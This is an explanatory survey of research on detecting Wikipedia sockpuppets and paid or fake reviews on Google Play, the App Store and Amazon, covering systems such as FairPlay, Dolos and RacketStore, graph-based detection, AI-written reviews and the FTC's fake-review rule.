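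### Software that looks for sockpuppets

Because there are so few investigators and so many cases, researchers have tried to automate part of the work. Solorio and colleagues made one of the first attempts in 2013, in *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*. According to Mielinytė, for each of 77 past investigations they trained a program on the main suspect's comments, using 239 features of style, such as the amount of punctuation and the number of emoticons. They then tested whether it could identify the same person's other accounts. It found 75% of them, and 68% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the suspect.

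Short comments were part of the problem. There were also few of them, since the accounts the program had to judge had written only eight on average, compared with about 80 for each suspect. When the same researchers used a larger set of 632 cases, a score that combines precision and recall rose only from 72% to 73%. The method must also be retrained for each new suspect.

Researchers proposed several other methods over the following years but tested them on different data, so nobody could tell which was best. Mielinytė, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, rebuilt three of them: one based on writing style, one on other traces of activity and one on both. She compared them on one collection of 146,886 comments by 4,966 users, half of them sockpuppets. She also trained several newer language models on the comments. The best was RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. It caught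 84.4% of the sockpuppets, and 89.3% of the accounts it flagged were sockpuppets. Its results were about as good on topics and periods absent from its training data.

Those figures depend on a sample in which half the accounts are sockpuppets. The model also flagged 9.8% of the honest users, so if only 1% of accounts were sockpuppets, about 92% of the accounts it flagged would be honest. Because of these false alarms, Mielinytė recommends the model only as an aid to human investigators. That seems right, since sockpuppets probably make up a much larger share of accounts that somebody has already reported, and a flag would be much more reliable there.

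RoBERTa classifies whether an account looks like a sockpuppet, so even after a correct flag, a Wikipedia investigator still has to show which accounts belong together. The older method was less accurate, but it was meant to identify those links.

*Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia* (Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues) is a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers compared the meaning of editors' changes instead of their writing style. They collected edits to 48 pages about Ukraine by 855 editors whom Wikipedia had blocked, for any reason, and by 1,133 whom it had not.

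The researchers used a language model to turn the text before and after each change into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. They then averaged the lists for each editor and used a clustering program to sort editors with similar averages into 176 groups.

The groups mostly reflected the subjects that people edited, and the map showed no clear division between blocked and unblocked editors. Six groups were more interesting, including one in which all seven editors had IP addresses from the same range. Nearly every edit in that group removed the same link, to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014. In another group, eight editors were fighting over an article on casualties of the war, and Wikipedia had blocked four of them as sockpuppets of the same person.

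Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose the program's settings to produce groups whose members Wikipedia had blocked for the same reason, and examined the groups with the highest shares of blocked editors. Since 43% of editors in the sample were blocked, about 11% of random groups of five would contain at least four blocked editors. One of the six highlighted groups fit this description, though its blocked members also shared a range of addresses. The four sockpuppets with a single owner are much better evidence that the method can find real groups.

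Prieto Chavana and colleagues suggest using the method to flag accounts with extremely similar edits for people to examine. They also point out that the method learns only from editors whom Wikipedia has already caught, and that those it has missed may behave differently. Because the method averages each account's edits, an operator could also evade it by giving each sockpuppet a hundred harmless edits on a different subject, which will make their averages less alike. An AI agent could make those edits easily, and they would also make the accounts look more trustworthy.

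Paid editors may already do something similar by hand. One experienced Wikipedian told the researchers about rumours of large sums, and reasoned that 10,000 for an article would pay for a team to build up reputations, cooperate and use VPNs.

### Nine accounts before the 2026 midterms

A case from the autumn of 2026 needed much less preparation. On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona's 1st district. It deleted a description of Shah as a moderate with a reputation for working across party lines, and added that Shah had appeared on a 2019 panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later it added that opponents had described Shah as a socialist. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. By then, the page had received about 10,800 views, according to *Sockpuppets rewrote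 Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by the news site Indicator.

Administrators blocked 4hgoat and twelve other accounts. In the ten weeks before the election, nine of the thirteen had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races. Most concerned candidates in five Republican-held districts that the Democrats hoped to win.

Two patterns exposed the accounts. Some shared devices and locations, which checkusers could see. Others tried to restore text minutes or hours after an administrator had blocked an earlier account for adding it, which anyone could see in the articles' histories. The edits to Shah's page matched the Republican campaign's portrayal, but that doesn't establish who ran the accounts, since a party worker, a consultant or an enthusiastic voter could have made the same changes.

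The accounts averaged 18 edits each on these pages and hardly needed a reputation, because most Wikipedia articles accept changes from new accounts immediately and an operator can discard the accounts after the election. The hurry to make changes before the vote also produced the second trace. If the operator had prepared spare accounts months earlier and waited a few days before restoring a deleted passage, those accounts would have been harder to connect with the first one, but the operator would have lost some of the time left before the vote.

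AI makes such accounts easier to prepare. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against article text written by AI. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup look for signs of it, such as references to books that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user pasted into an article. These signs mostly expose careless people, since an operator can check the references and delete the remarks.

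The rule lets volunteers act on the text without first proving who runs the account, which is quicker than a sockpuppet investigation. But it does little to help link accounts, because two strangers who use the same chatbot may write alike. An investigator who finds the same AI-written phrases in two accounts would still need to know whether the accounts share a device, a client or an unusual interest in one congressional district.

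## Google Play and the App Store: reviewers for hire

The Orangemoody accounts needed some standing of their own to impress customers, but in an app store the public score belongs to the app, and hired reviewers use their accounts to raise it. Google keeps its search ranking formula secret, but ratings, reviews and install counts play a fundamental part, according to *FairPlay* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2017). *RacketStore* (Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues) cites estimates that an app must be among the first five results for a search term to make money, and that 80% of people check ratings and reviews before installing one. A new app with no reviews is therefore hard to find and looks unattractive to anyone who does find it.

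Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, identified 43 services that supply developers with reviews on request. Thirty-four sell reviews, for example in packages of 50. The other nine are exchanges, where a developer earns a credit for reviewing somebody else's app and spends it on a review of their own app. They call all these reviews fake, even if the reviewer has used the app and likes it, because somebody requested and rewarded the reviews.

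Developers can also buy installs from platforms that advertise apps to people who earn small rewards for installing them. In *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) published a simple voice-recording app and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679, and the app's public install count rose from 0 to over 1,000. A day after installing it, only seven of these users pressed the record button, which was the app's only function. Such installs cost about 6 cents each, compared with $1.22 through ordinary advertising.

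The developer of an app with bought installs isn't necessarily dishonest. Farooqi and colleagues wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps they had seen on these platforms. Only three replied, and none of them had known their apps were on the platforms. One had hired several marketing firms to find genuine users.

### Why workers keep their accounts

Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems*, surveyed 58 people who sold fake reviews and similar services, and asked 44 of them how many reviews they could write and what they charged. Those on the site Freelancer said they could write an average of 250 reviews for a single app. Prices across five sites ranged from 56 cents to $10 per review.

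The other 14 answered a longer questionnaire. Ten controlled more than five Google Play accounts each, and one had more than 100. Three belonged to teams of more than ten people and shared accounts with others. Four said they never abandoned an account, and five said they used each account until they could no longer log in. Sellers may exaggerate, but the researchers found some support for this last claim. Of the 2,664 accounts they had attributed to workers, 2,068 were still active when they checked more than a year later.

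Workers reuse accounts because each one takes money and effort to set up. To review an Android app, a user needs a Google account and a device registered to it, and is supposed to install the app first. If a worker used an account only once, a single job would have to cover its whole cost. Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 other workers in 2018 for *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*. These workers charged about $2 per review on average, but two of them quoted $8 and $10 for a review from an account they would then abandon.

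Some of these businesses were large. One man said his team of 13 ran 80,000 accounts, and another described having more than 1,000 phones and a team that kept them charged. Several kept spreadsheets to rotate their accounts from job to job. Half of the 18 also recruited ordinary people to post from their own phones and accounts. One ran a phone repair shop and wrote reviews on the phones customers left with him.

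If a worker uses the same 50 accounts to promote 40 apps, every pair of those accounts has 40 apps in common. FairPlay and Dolos, two systems from the same research group, look for this pattern.

### FairPlay: co-reviewers, ratings and permissions

FairPlay examines one app at a time. It builds an interaction graph in which each point is a user who reviewed the app, and each line carries a number, w, showing how many apps the two users have both reviewed. It then looks for groups in which this number is high on average:

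ρ = Σw / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of users in the group, and the sum covers all the lines between them. Since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, ρ is the average number of apps that a pair shares. Rahman and colleagues set FairPlay to report groups in which ρ is at least 3.

Testing every possible group would take too long, so FairPlay builds groups gradually:

1. It takes the reviews from one day and tries each reviewer as the start of a group.
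2. It adds whichever reviewer has the most apps in common with the existing members, and continues as long as ρ stays at 3 or above.
3. It keeps the densest group from that day and tries to add reviewers from the next day, then the day after, until a day adds nobody.
4. It repeats the search from every other day on which the app received reviews.

In one weather app, this method found 37 reviewers, any two of whom had reviewed at least 115 of the same apps.

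FairPlay combines these groups with other evidence. It uses the reviewer's history and the review's text to estimate which reviews are fake, calculates how much they change the app's average rating, and searches the remaining reviews for complaints. It also looks for sudden bursts of praise and for unusual ratios of ratings to installs. For example, an app with 900 ratings and 1,000 installs would look odd, because apps typically had about one rating per hundred installs.

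Finally, FairPlay counts the permissions an app requests, such as access to the user's location, and checks whether later updates request more dangerous ones. Such requests are mainly a sign of malware, but malware developers seem to buy reviews too. Trained only on fraudulent and honest apps, FairPlay flagged 61% to 76% of 212 malicious apps as fraudulent, depending on the learning method.

A statistical model uses 28 such measurements to classify apps as fraudulent or honest. Rahman and colleagues tested it on 201 apps that known fraudulent accounts had reviewed and 200 honest ones. It classified 97.7% correctly and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest apps. When they ran it on 1,600 other apps, it flagged 372, or 23%.

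That 23% is less certain than the test results suggest. The honest apps came from organisations such as the broadcasters NBC and PBS, or had an obvious business behind them, so the 1% error rate may not apply to an app from a small game studio with a few dozen loyal fans. The researchers point out that 93% of the flagged apps contained at least one dense group of reviewers, but this doesn't independently confirm the model's classifications, because measurements of such groups were among those that most influenced it.

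### Dolos: from a group of accounts to a worker

If a store only removes fake reviews, the people who wrote them can take another job. Dolos is meant to identify each worker's profile on a freelancing site, which is linked to a bank account. This is harder than finding a suspicious group of accounts, because developers often hire several workers for the same app. Dolos therefore has to work out which accounts belong to the same worker before it can identify that worker.

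It starts with a graph like FairPlay's and divides it in two by cutting the lines with the smallest total weight. To decide whether the division makes sense, it counts triangles, meaning sets of three accounts in which every pair has reviewed apps in common:

ρ = t / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6]

Here t is the number of triangles among n accounts, and the expression in brackets is the number there would be if a line joined every pair. Dolos accepts the division if both halves are denser than the whole and the whole's density is below 0.5. It then tries to divide each half again, but leaves groups of fewer than five accounts out of its results.

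Suppose two workers have each used six accounts to promote the same app, and the workers have no other apps in common. Each set of six accounts contains 20 triangles, so the whole graph has 40 out of a possible 220, a density of 0.18. Separating the two sets removes no edges and leaves two halves, each with a density of 1. Dolos accepts that cut and then stops, because neither half has a density below 0.5.

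Real workers are sometimes hired for the same job, but not often. Rahman and colleagues studied 161 review and install jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. The eight most successful workers had each won between 8 and 15 of them, but no two workers had won more than four of the same jobs.

Once Dolos has the groups, it collects everything each group wrote about the app and measures features such as punctuation, misspellings and common pairs of words. It then selects the known worker whose style is the most likely match.

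To learn those styles, the researchers contacted 100 workers, and 23 of them revealed the accounts they controlled. Each had between 22 and 86, for a total of 1,356. A separate model, trained on which apps these accounts had reviewed in common with other accounts, attributed another 1,308 accounts to the same 23 people. The researchers then tested Dolos on 640 apps that these workers had heavily promoted. It matched 95% of 1,690 sets of reviews to the right worker and identified at least one worker for 97.5% of the apps.

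The workers' own disclosures are unusually good ground truth, but they cover only about half of the accounts. A model labeled the rest and could have been wrong. The test was also easier than real use because every set of reviews belonged to one of the 23 workers whose writing Dolos had learned. As the researchers describe it, the matching step always names the most likely known worker, so it would attribute a stranger's reviews to the wrong person, which is a serious problem for a system meant to help companies pursue individuals.

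### What Dolos found in 13,087 apps

Rahman and colleagues also ran Dolos on 13,087 randomly chosen apps with 820,760 reviews, which they had monitored for more than six months. Dolos found suspicious groups of at least five accounts in 1,056 apps, or 8%.

However, it also found such groups in 30% of 219 apps from reputable developers. Those apps averaged about 175 reviews each, compared with 63 for the random sample, so they had more chances to attract five people with similar tastes. The researchers found that the largest groups in honest apps consisted of people who liked the same games or used popular apps such as Facebook. A group of five is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Larger groups are stronger evidence, because the densest group had more than ten accounts in 80% of the heavily promoted apps but in only 7% of the honest ones.

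The researchers looked for further evidence in 231 of the 1,056 apps, where every account in at least one group was connected to every other. The 23 known workers had reviewed 169 of them. About a quarter of the reviews repeated the text of another review of the same app, and one account had reposted its review 37 times after Google filtered it out. The known workers' reviews are better evidence than the repeated text, which would prove little alone. In Martens and Maalej's data, 16% of ordinary App Store reviews were duplicates, though not necessarily of reviews of the same app. The paper reports no such follow-up for the remaining 825 apps.

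### Lockstep reviews of apps that pay for installs

Lockstep behaviour is when many accounts act on the same items at about the same times. Alongside their 2018 interviews, Rahman and colleagues collected 1,164 accounts from 39 other workers. Twenty-five had used at least half their accounts on the same sets of apps. One had used the same 15 accounts on almost all of 40 apps, usually in the same order. The other 14 workers showed much less of this pattern, so detectors that rely on it would probably miss many of their accounts.

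In *Erasing Labor with Labor*, Singh, Desur and colleagues (2022) looked for lockstep reviews of 60 apps that pay people to install other apps. They collected 319,198 reviews over five months, separated those that would raise an app's rating from those that would lower it, and used an algorithm to find sudden increases in either kind. Among the 50 most suspicious clusters of favourable reviews, 47 contained at least one pair of near-identical reviews.

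These matches are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because the matching reviews were at most three or four words long, such as "good app" and "very good app". The clusters also averaged 94 reviews, which gives more than 4,000 possible pairs, so at least two people would probably have written "good app" without copying. Only 21 of the 50 clusters of unfavourable reviews contained a match, but those clusters averaged about nine reviews, so there were far fewer pairs to compare. Singh and colleagues call their results preliminary.

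Some reviews are more direct evidence. One user wrote, "I rated it 5 stars to get credits". That user may have been a real person with one account and no connection to the other reviewers, rather than a sockpuppet.

### Evidence from the phone

Ordinary people who post a few paid reviews between personal tasks are harder to find from public records, so Hernandez and colleagues collected data from phones directly. Between October 2019 and April 2020, they paid people to install an app, RacketStore, that recorded every five seconds which app was on screen, and also recorded which accounts were on the phone. It ran on 580 devices belonging to workers from Facebook groups and 223 belonging to regular users, though not every device supplied every measurement.

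| Measurement | Workers' devices | Regular devices |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail accounts on a device (median) | 21 | 2 |
| Reviews from a device's accounts (average) | 209 | 1.9 |
| Days between install and review (median) | 5 | 22 |
| Reviews within a day of installing | 13,376 of 40,397 | 4 of 35 |

The differences in accounts and reviews are very large. The comparison of waiting times is less reliable because the researchers could measure the wait for only 35 of the regular users' reviews.

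Hernandez and colleagues trained a model on 178 devices belonging to workers and 88 regular devices that had supplied at least two days of data. In testing, it found 93.8% of the workers' devices, and 96.8% of the devices it flagged belonged to workers. At least 123 of the 178 also showed signs of personal use, so the method doesn't depend on phones being used only to promote apps.

A worker could look more normal by keeping fewer accounts on each phone and using the apps for longer, but would then post fewer reviews and earn less. The main obstacle to using this data is that outsiders need the phone owner's consent to see it. Google could collect it through its own store app, but that would somewhat reduce everybody's privacy. The researchers suggest running the model on the phone and reporting only suspicious activity, though the store's software would still monitor how people use their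 apps.

### What the stores block and what they miss

These researchers collected their data between 2014 and 2022, and repeated wording has since become a less reliable sign of paid reviews. In 2018, most of the interviewed workers said they wrote reviews manually, and the most common texts in the accounts that Rahman and colleagues collected included "good" and "nice app". Language models can now vary the wording, but they don't replace the phones used to post reviews, so device records may remain useful for longer than wording.

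The stores use AI as well. Apple uses it alongside human staff throughout its review moderation, according to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). In 2025 Apple processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews and blocked close to 195 million of them, about 15%, before they appeared. It also rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create fraudulent customer accounts and deactivated 40.4 million accounts. Google reports that it blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in the same year.

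These numbers show that the stores face a lot of attempted fraud, but not how much of it succeeds. Even assuming that all 195 million ratings and reviews Apple blocked were fraudulent, we don't know how many it missed. If there were 200 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in total, Apple caught 97.5% of them and 5 million got through. If there were 390 million, it caught half, and more than one in six of all the ratings and reviews it published were fraudulent. The number of rejected accounts is even harder to interpret, since one operator with a script may try thousands of times.

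Changes from year to year are ambiguous too. Google blocked fewer bad apps in 2025 than in 2024 and said its defences had discouraged people from submitting them, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. The drop could also mean that more bad apps escaped notice.

Measuring how many paid reviews escape deletion requires tracking reviews that are known to be paid for. Most of the workers interviewed in 2018 said that Google deleted less than 5% of their reviews, while four said 10–20%. They had a commercial reason to understate deletions, but Hernandez and colleagues later found 217,041 reviews still on Google Play from accounts on workers' phones. Some of those may have been honest opinions, and nobody outside Google knows how many others it had already removed. Apple's announcement doesn't include an estimate of how many fraudulent reviews the company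 missed.

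## Amazon: paid reviews and the network that gives them away

Many of the paid reviewers on Google Play ran dozens of accounts each, which helped researchers trace groups of accounts to individual workers. Amazon sellers who want fake praise often recruit ordinary customers instead. The customer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back from the seller.

### How a refunded purchase works

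Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, surveyed 38 brokers and 36 shoppers whom they had found through Facebook groups. A typical job goes like this:

1. A seller gives a broker a list of products that need reviews, and the broker advertises them in Facebook groups.
2. A shopper chooses a product, finds it on Amazon with an ordinary keyword search, pays the full price and sends the broker a screenshot of the order.
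3. The shopper waits 10 to 15 days after delivery, posts a five-star review and sends a second screenshot once Amazon has published it.
4. The seller refunds the shopper, usually through PayPal, and pays the broker $4 or $5.

The brokers lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and said their sellers were in China. The shoppers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. One shopper had furnished much of a new home this way. Another resold the products on Facebook for about 75% of their price and had made over $300 in the previous month.

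Most of the checks in earlier cases help little here. The account belongs to a real customer who also buys things without a refund. The purchase is real too, since Amazon took a payment and delivered a product, and the shopper wrote the review after receiving it. But before opening the box, the shopper had already agreed to give five stars, so the rating isn't an independent judgment. The agreement and the refund both happen outside Amazon.

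Brokers also teach shoppers to look natural by browsing similar products first, adding photos to the review, writing at least 300 words and not buying from one seller too often. Eleven shoppers said they left negative reviews of products they had bought without a refund, even when the products were good, so that they wouldn't seem too easy to please. These reviews lowered the ratings of sellers who had nothing to do with the trade.

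Brokers tell shoppers not to use coupons or gift card balances, but Amazon applies a gift card balance automatically, so shoppers have to untick a box. Oak and Shafiq suggest finding these shoppers by looking for customers who deliberately refuse a discount. This might work for a while, although brokers could easily drop the rule once they noticed.

Oak and Shafiq also tested whether the reviews themselves looked unusual. They posed as shoppers, and eight brokers sent them spreadsheets listing about 1,600 products. They compared these with 1,600 similar products that Amazon sold itself, training several models on 36 features of the reviews, such as length, punctuation, star ratings and photos. The best model classified 82% of products correctly, but it wrongly flagged nearly one in five of the comparison products. That result may be too favourable, because the model could have learned to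 distinguish Amazon's own products from those of outside sellers.

Amazon didn't do much better, as far as outsiders could see. Over six weeks, it removed only 20 of the 1,600 products, and nearly half of the 1,600 lost no reviews. Some sellers who did lose reviews bought more. Amazon may also have blocked other paid reviews before they appeared, but Oak and Shafiq couldn't measure that.

### Watching sellers buy

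He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, got their ground truth from the same kind of Facebook group. They found about 23 groups active on a typical day, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants randomly sampled products from groups every week, which produced a set of about 1,500 products whose sellers had openly tried to buy reviews.

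They compared these with 2,714 competing products. For each product in the Facebook sample, they took the two that appeared most often in the same search results within a week of its first Facebook post. This is fairer than a comparison with Amazon's own stock, since the products were competing for the same customers. However, some of the competitors may have bought reviews undetected, and a model that correctly flagged them would have been marked wrong.

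The researchers knew which products had bought reviews but not which of their reviews were paid for. Their method therefore identifies products. They drew an interaction graph in which each point is a product, and a line joins two products if at least one person has reviewed both. (FairPlay, the system for app stores, did the reverse and joined reviewers who had apps in common.)

### Shared reviewers by chance and through a broker

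A rough calculation shows why shared reviewers are informative. Later in the study, He and colleagues used a dataset covering Amazon's whole Home & Kitchen category, with about 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers. That is about 170 reviews per product. If two products each drew 170 reviewers at random from the 6.1 million, the expected number of shared reviewers would be

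170 × 170 / 6,100,000 ≈ 0.005

About one pair of products in 200 would then share a reviewer. The category contains about two billion pairs, so about 24,000 would share two reviewers, a few dozen would share three, and probably none would share four.

If two sellers each buy 40 reviews from a broker with 500 regular shoppers, the expected number of shared reviewers is 40 × 40 / 500, or 3.2, which is nearly 700 times the number expected by chance. A broker could reduce the overlap by recruiting more people. With 16,000 shoppers, the expected number would fall to 0.1, still about 20 times the number expected by chance.

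As in the app stores, honest customers with similar tastes also review some of the same products, so a couple of shared reviewers is weak evidence of paid reviews. He and colleagues therefore looked at the wider pattern of shared reviewers around each product.

One of Oak and Shafiq's shoppers had noticed such a pattern. After the shopper bought a vacuum cleaner through a broker, the broker offered more products. Amazon was already recommending one of them, under a heading about what people with similar purchases had bought. The shopper concluded that buying too many products from one broker would look suspicious.

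### What the graph measures

He and colleagues calculated four numbers for each product. The first, its degree, is the total number of reviewers it has in common with other products. The second, the clustering coefficient, measures whether the products it is joined to are also joined to one another:

C = L / [k(k − 1)/2]

Here k is the number of neighbours, meaning products that share a reviewer with this one, and L is the number of pairs of neighbours that share a reviewer. For example, a popular kettle might share reviewers with a lamp, a doormat, a dog bed and a curtain rail. These four neighbours make six pairs, and if none of the pairs share a reviewer, C is 0. If all four neighbours had used the same broker, five of the six pairs might share reviewers, and C would be 0.83.

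The third number is eigenvector centrality, which is high for products whose neighbours also have high scores:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the score of product i, Aᵢⱼ records the connection between products i and j, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores in proportion. A product therefore scores higher if it shares reviewers with well-connected products than if it shares them with isolated ones. The fourth number, PageRank, is similar but gives less weight to a neighbour that has many neighbours of its own.

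The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with other kinds of evidence. "Metadata" includes star ratings, the number of reviews and the time between them.

| Evidence | Classified correctly | Buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (four measures) | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
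| Graph (clustering and eigenvector centrality only) | 81.2% | 78.7% | 16.8% |
| Metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Two numbers from the graph did about as well as a long list of metadata, which is impressive. But the graph's lead in accuracy was only one percentage point, and it produced more false alarms than either metadata or words. He and colleagues stress that the graph caught the most buyers and describe this as important for platforms that want to avoid false positives. The share of buyers caught does not measure how many honest sellers a platform would accuse, though. Words produced the fewest false alarms of any single source of evidence.

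The stronger argument for the graph is that sellers would find it hard to change. A seller can easily ask for different wording, but needs a supply of new shoppers to avoid sharing reviewers with other sellers who buy reviews. That seems right, although He and colleagues didn't test the method against sellers who knew about it.

### Finding the buyers without labels

Most platforms don't have research assistants in the Facebook groups, so He and colleagues also tried a version that needs no labelled examples. They used K-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to divide the 65,000 Home & Kitchen products into 20 clusters by metadata and graph measures. Two clusters contained only 3.4% of all the products but about 70% of those suspected of having paid reviews. In one of the two, 83% of the products were suspected.

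The researchers' own trained model had flagged these suspect products, because nobody knew which sellers in this larger dataset had really bought reviews. The model and the clustering also used many of the same measurements. The result shows that the flagged products are concentrated in a small part of the graph, but it doesn't independently measure the unsupervised method's accuracy.

The model also seems to have behaved differently on the larger dataset. If 3.4% of the products contained 70% of the suspects, the model flagged at most about 5% of the category. In the earlier test, it wrongly flagged 12% of the comparison products alone. It may wrongly flag fewer ordinary products in the larger dataset, or it may miss more review buyers, but there is no way to tell which without ground truth.

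He and colleagues recommend that Amazon punish the sellers who buy fake reviews, whereas it had mostly targeted the people who write them. They advise against automatic bans because a seller could get a competitor banned by buying fake reviews for it. They prefer moving suspected products down the search results, which would cancel the benefit of the reviews and do less damage than a ban if the suspicion were wrong.

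### Real and generated reviews

He and colleagues collected their data before chatbots became widely available. Five of Oak and Shafiq's shoppers said they ignored the advice on length because they found it hard to invent a long, positive review. A language model can now write one in seconds.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell AI-written product reviews from human ones. They took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from an Amazon dataset and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25. They told the model to vary the lengths, use a casual tone and include about five mistakes for every ten reviews. In the main experiment, 288 British adults read all 50 reviews and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

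The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones. Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident participants were no more accurate.

Seven language models from early 2025 did no better, with accuracies between 36% and 50%. On average they detected only 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and o1 missed nearly all of the reviews it had generated.

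People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted praise, so they often took enthusiastic real reviews for fakes and were more easily fooled by generated complaints. The models tended to judge longer reviews as real, which made them more accurate on long real reviews and less accurate on long generated ones. The generated reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, which may help explain why two of the models scored well below chance. Spelling and grammar mistakes made real reviews easier for the models to recognise, but a forger can ask for mistakes in generated reviews, as the researchers did.

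The experiment used only 50 reviews and one generator, and the models had no special training for the task. It is good evidence that a casual reader can't spot a carefully prompted review, but weaker evidence about what a specialised detector could do. Newer models may also be better at writing reviews and recognising them.

On Amazon, too, knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote a review is only partly useful for judging whether it is honest. An honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a real opinion, and a shopper who was promised a refund for a review may write every word by hand. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. That would stop an operator from posting thousands of generated reviews without buying the products, but it would not stop shoppers in the refund trade, because they already have proof of purchase.

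### Fake profiles written by AI agents

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, August 2026) combines text with structure and timing to detect fake profiles in recommender systems, which suggest products based on what similar users liked. An attacker creates fake users who give ordinary ratings to many items and top ratings to the one the attacker wants to promote.

TH-GNN builds a graph of users, reviews and items and learns which connections are typical of fake users. It also records the time of each review and the gaps between a user's reviews, since a campaign may create many profiles in a short time. It uses the language model RoBERTa to represent the text of the reviews and product descriptions, and checks how well that text fits the rest of the profile.

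The researchers simulated all the attacks by adding fake profiles to four public datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon reviews of books and of clothing, and Yelp reviews of local businesses. None of the data is more recent than 2018. They used five kinds of attack, including Agent4SR, in which an AI agent invents a persona, writes 10 to 20 plausible reviews of other items and then gives the target the highest rating. People directed these agents, and no real shoppers saw the results.

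The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

TH-GNN averaged 0.870 across all attacks and 0.825 against the AI agents' profiles, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector. Removing the timing evidence lowered its score the most overall, but removing the text lowered it more against the AI agents than against an attack that generated only ratings. Fluent text can apparently still help a detector that compares it with the user's other behaviour.

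Some of the published figures are inconsistent. TH-GNN reportedly caught about 83% of the AI agents' profiles and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine users. In the heaviest attacks, the researchers added 50 fake profiles for every 1,000 genuine users. At those rates, TH-GNN would correctly flag about 42 fakes and wrongly flag 44 genuine users, for an F1 of about 0.61. With fewer fakes, F1 would be lower. At least one of the reported numbers must therefore be wrong or come from a different mix of users, so the comparison between detectors is more useful than the scores.

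The timing evidence may also be weaker outside a simulation. Brokers of paid Amazon reviews already tell shoppers to wait before posting, and an AI agent could spread its reviews over months. Swarup and colleagues leave it to future work to study attacks designed to avoid the timing check.

### Products with few reviews

Sellers of new products have an especially strong reason to buy reviews, but a new product has few reviewers to compare with those of other products. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, designed a method for this problem and for networks that change every day. The method first scores each account on how varied its connections are and how repetitive the pattern around it is. A second model then learns how much weight to give each of the account's neighbours, based on their scores and how close together in time they acted.

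The paper reports 89.8% accuracy on Amazon and 88.3% on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network where the researchers treated videos as products and people who liked or commented on them as reviewers. These figures are identical to those it gives for items with more than 200 reviews. On Amazon products with fewer than 50 reviews, accuracy fell to 74.5%, and an older, simpler graph method had a slightly higher F1 score (0.730 against 0.724).

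Zhang and colleagues also removed reviewers with fewer than three reviews from the Amazon data, which would exclude somebody who had only taken one or two refunds. Their description of the data doesn't explain how they decided which reviewers were fake. If the labels came from suspicious patterns in the graph, a graph method would do well at reproducing them. The labels from He and colleagues are more convincing because they came from watching sellers ask for reviews.

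### Penalties for buying reviews

Evidence of that kind is also more useful in court than an unusual clustering coefficient. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalized a rule against fake reviews that lets it go straight to federal court to seek fines. The FTC had argued that people who used fake reviews had little fear of punishment because it lacked an efficient way to seek fines, according to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule on Reviews and Testimonials Means for Enforcement* (2024).

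The FTC's rule bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows fines for those who knowingly break it (NutraIngredients, *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials*, 2024). It also bans rewards that depend on a review expressing a particular opinion (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). A refund in exchange for five stars is a clear example. The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that the shopper disliked the product or that a machine wrote the text.

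In October 2026 the maximum fine was $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted each review as a violation, a seller who bought 100 could owe up to $5.3 million. That should worry a company with assets in the United States more than a small seller in China working through a broker in Bangladesh.

Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies, National Law Review reported. The conduct included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

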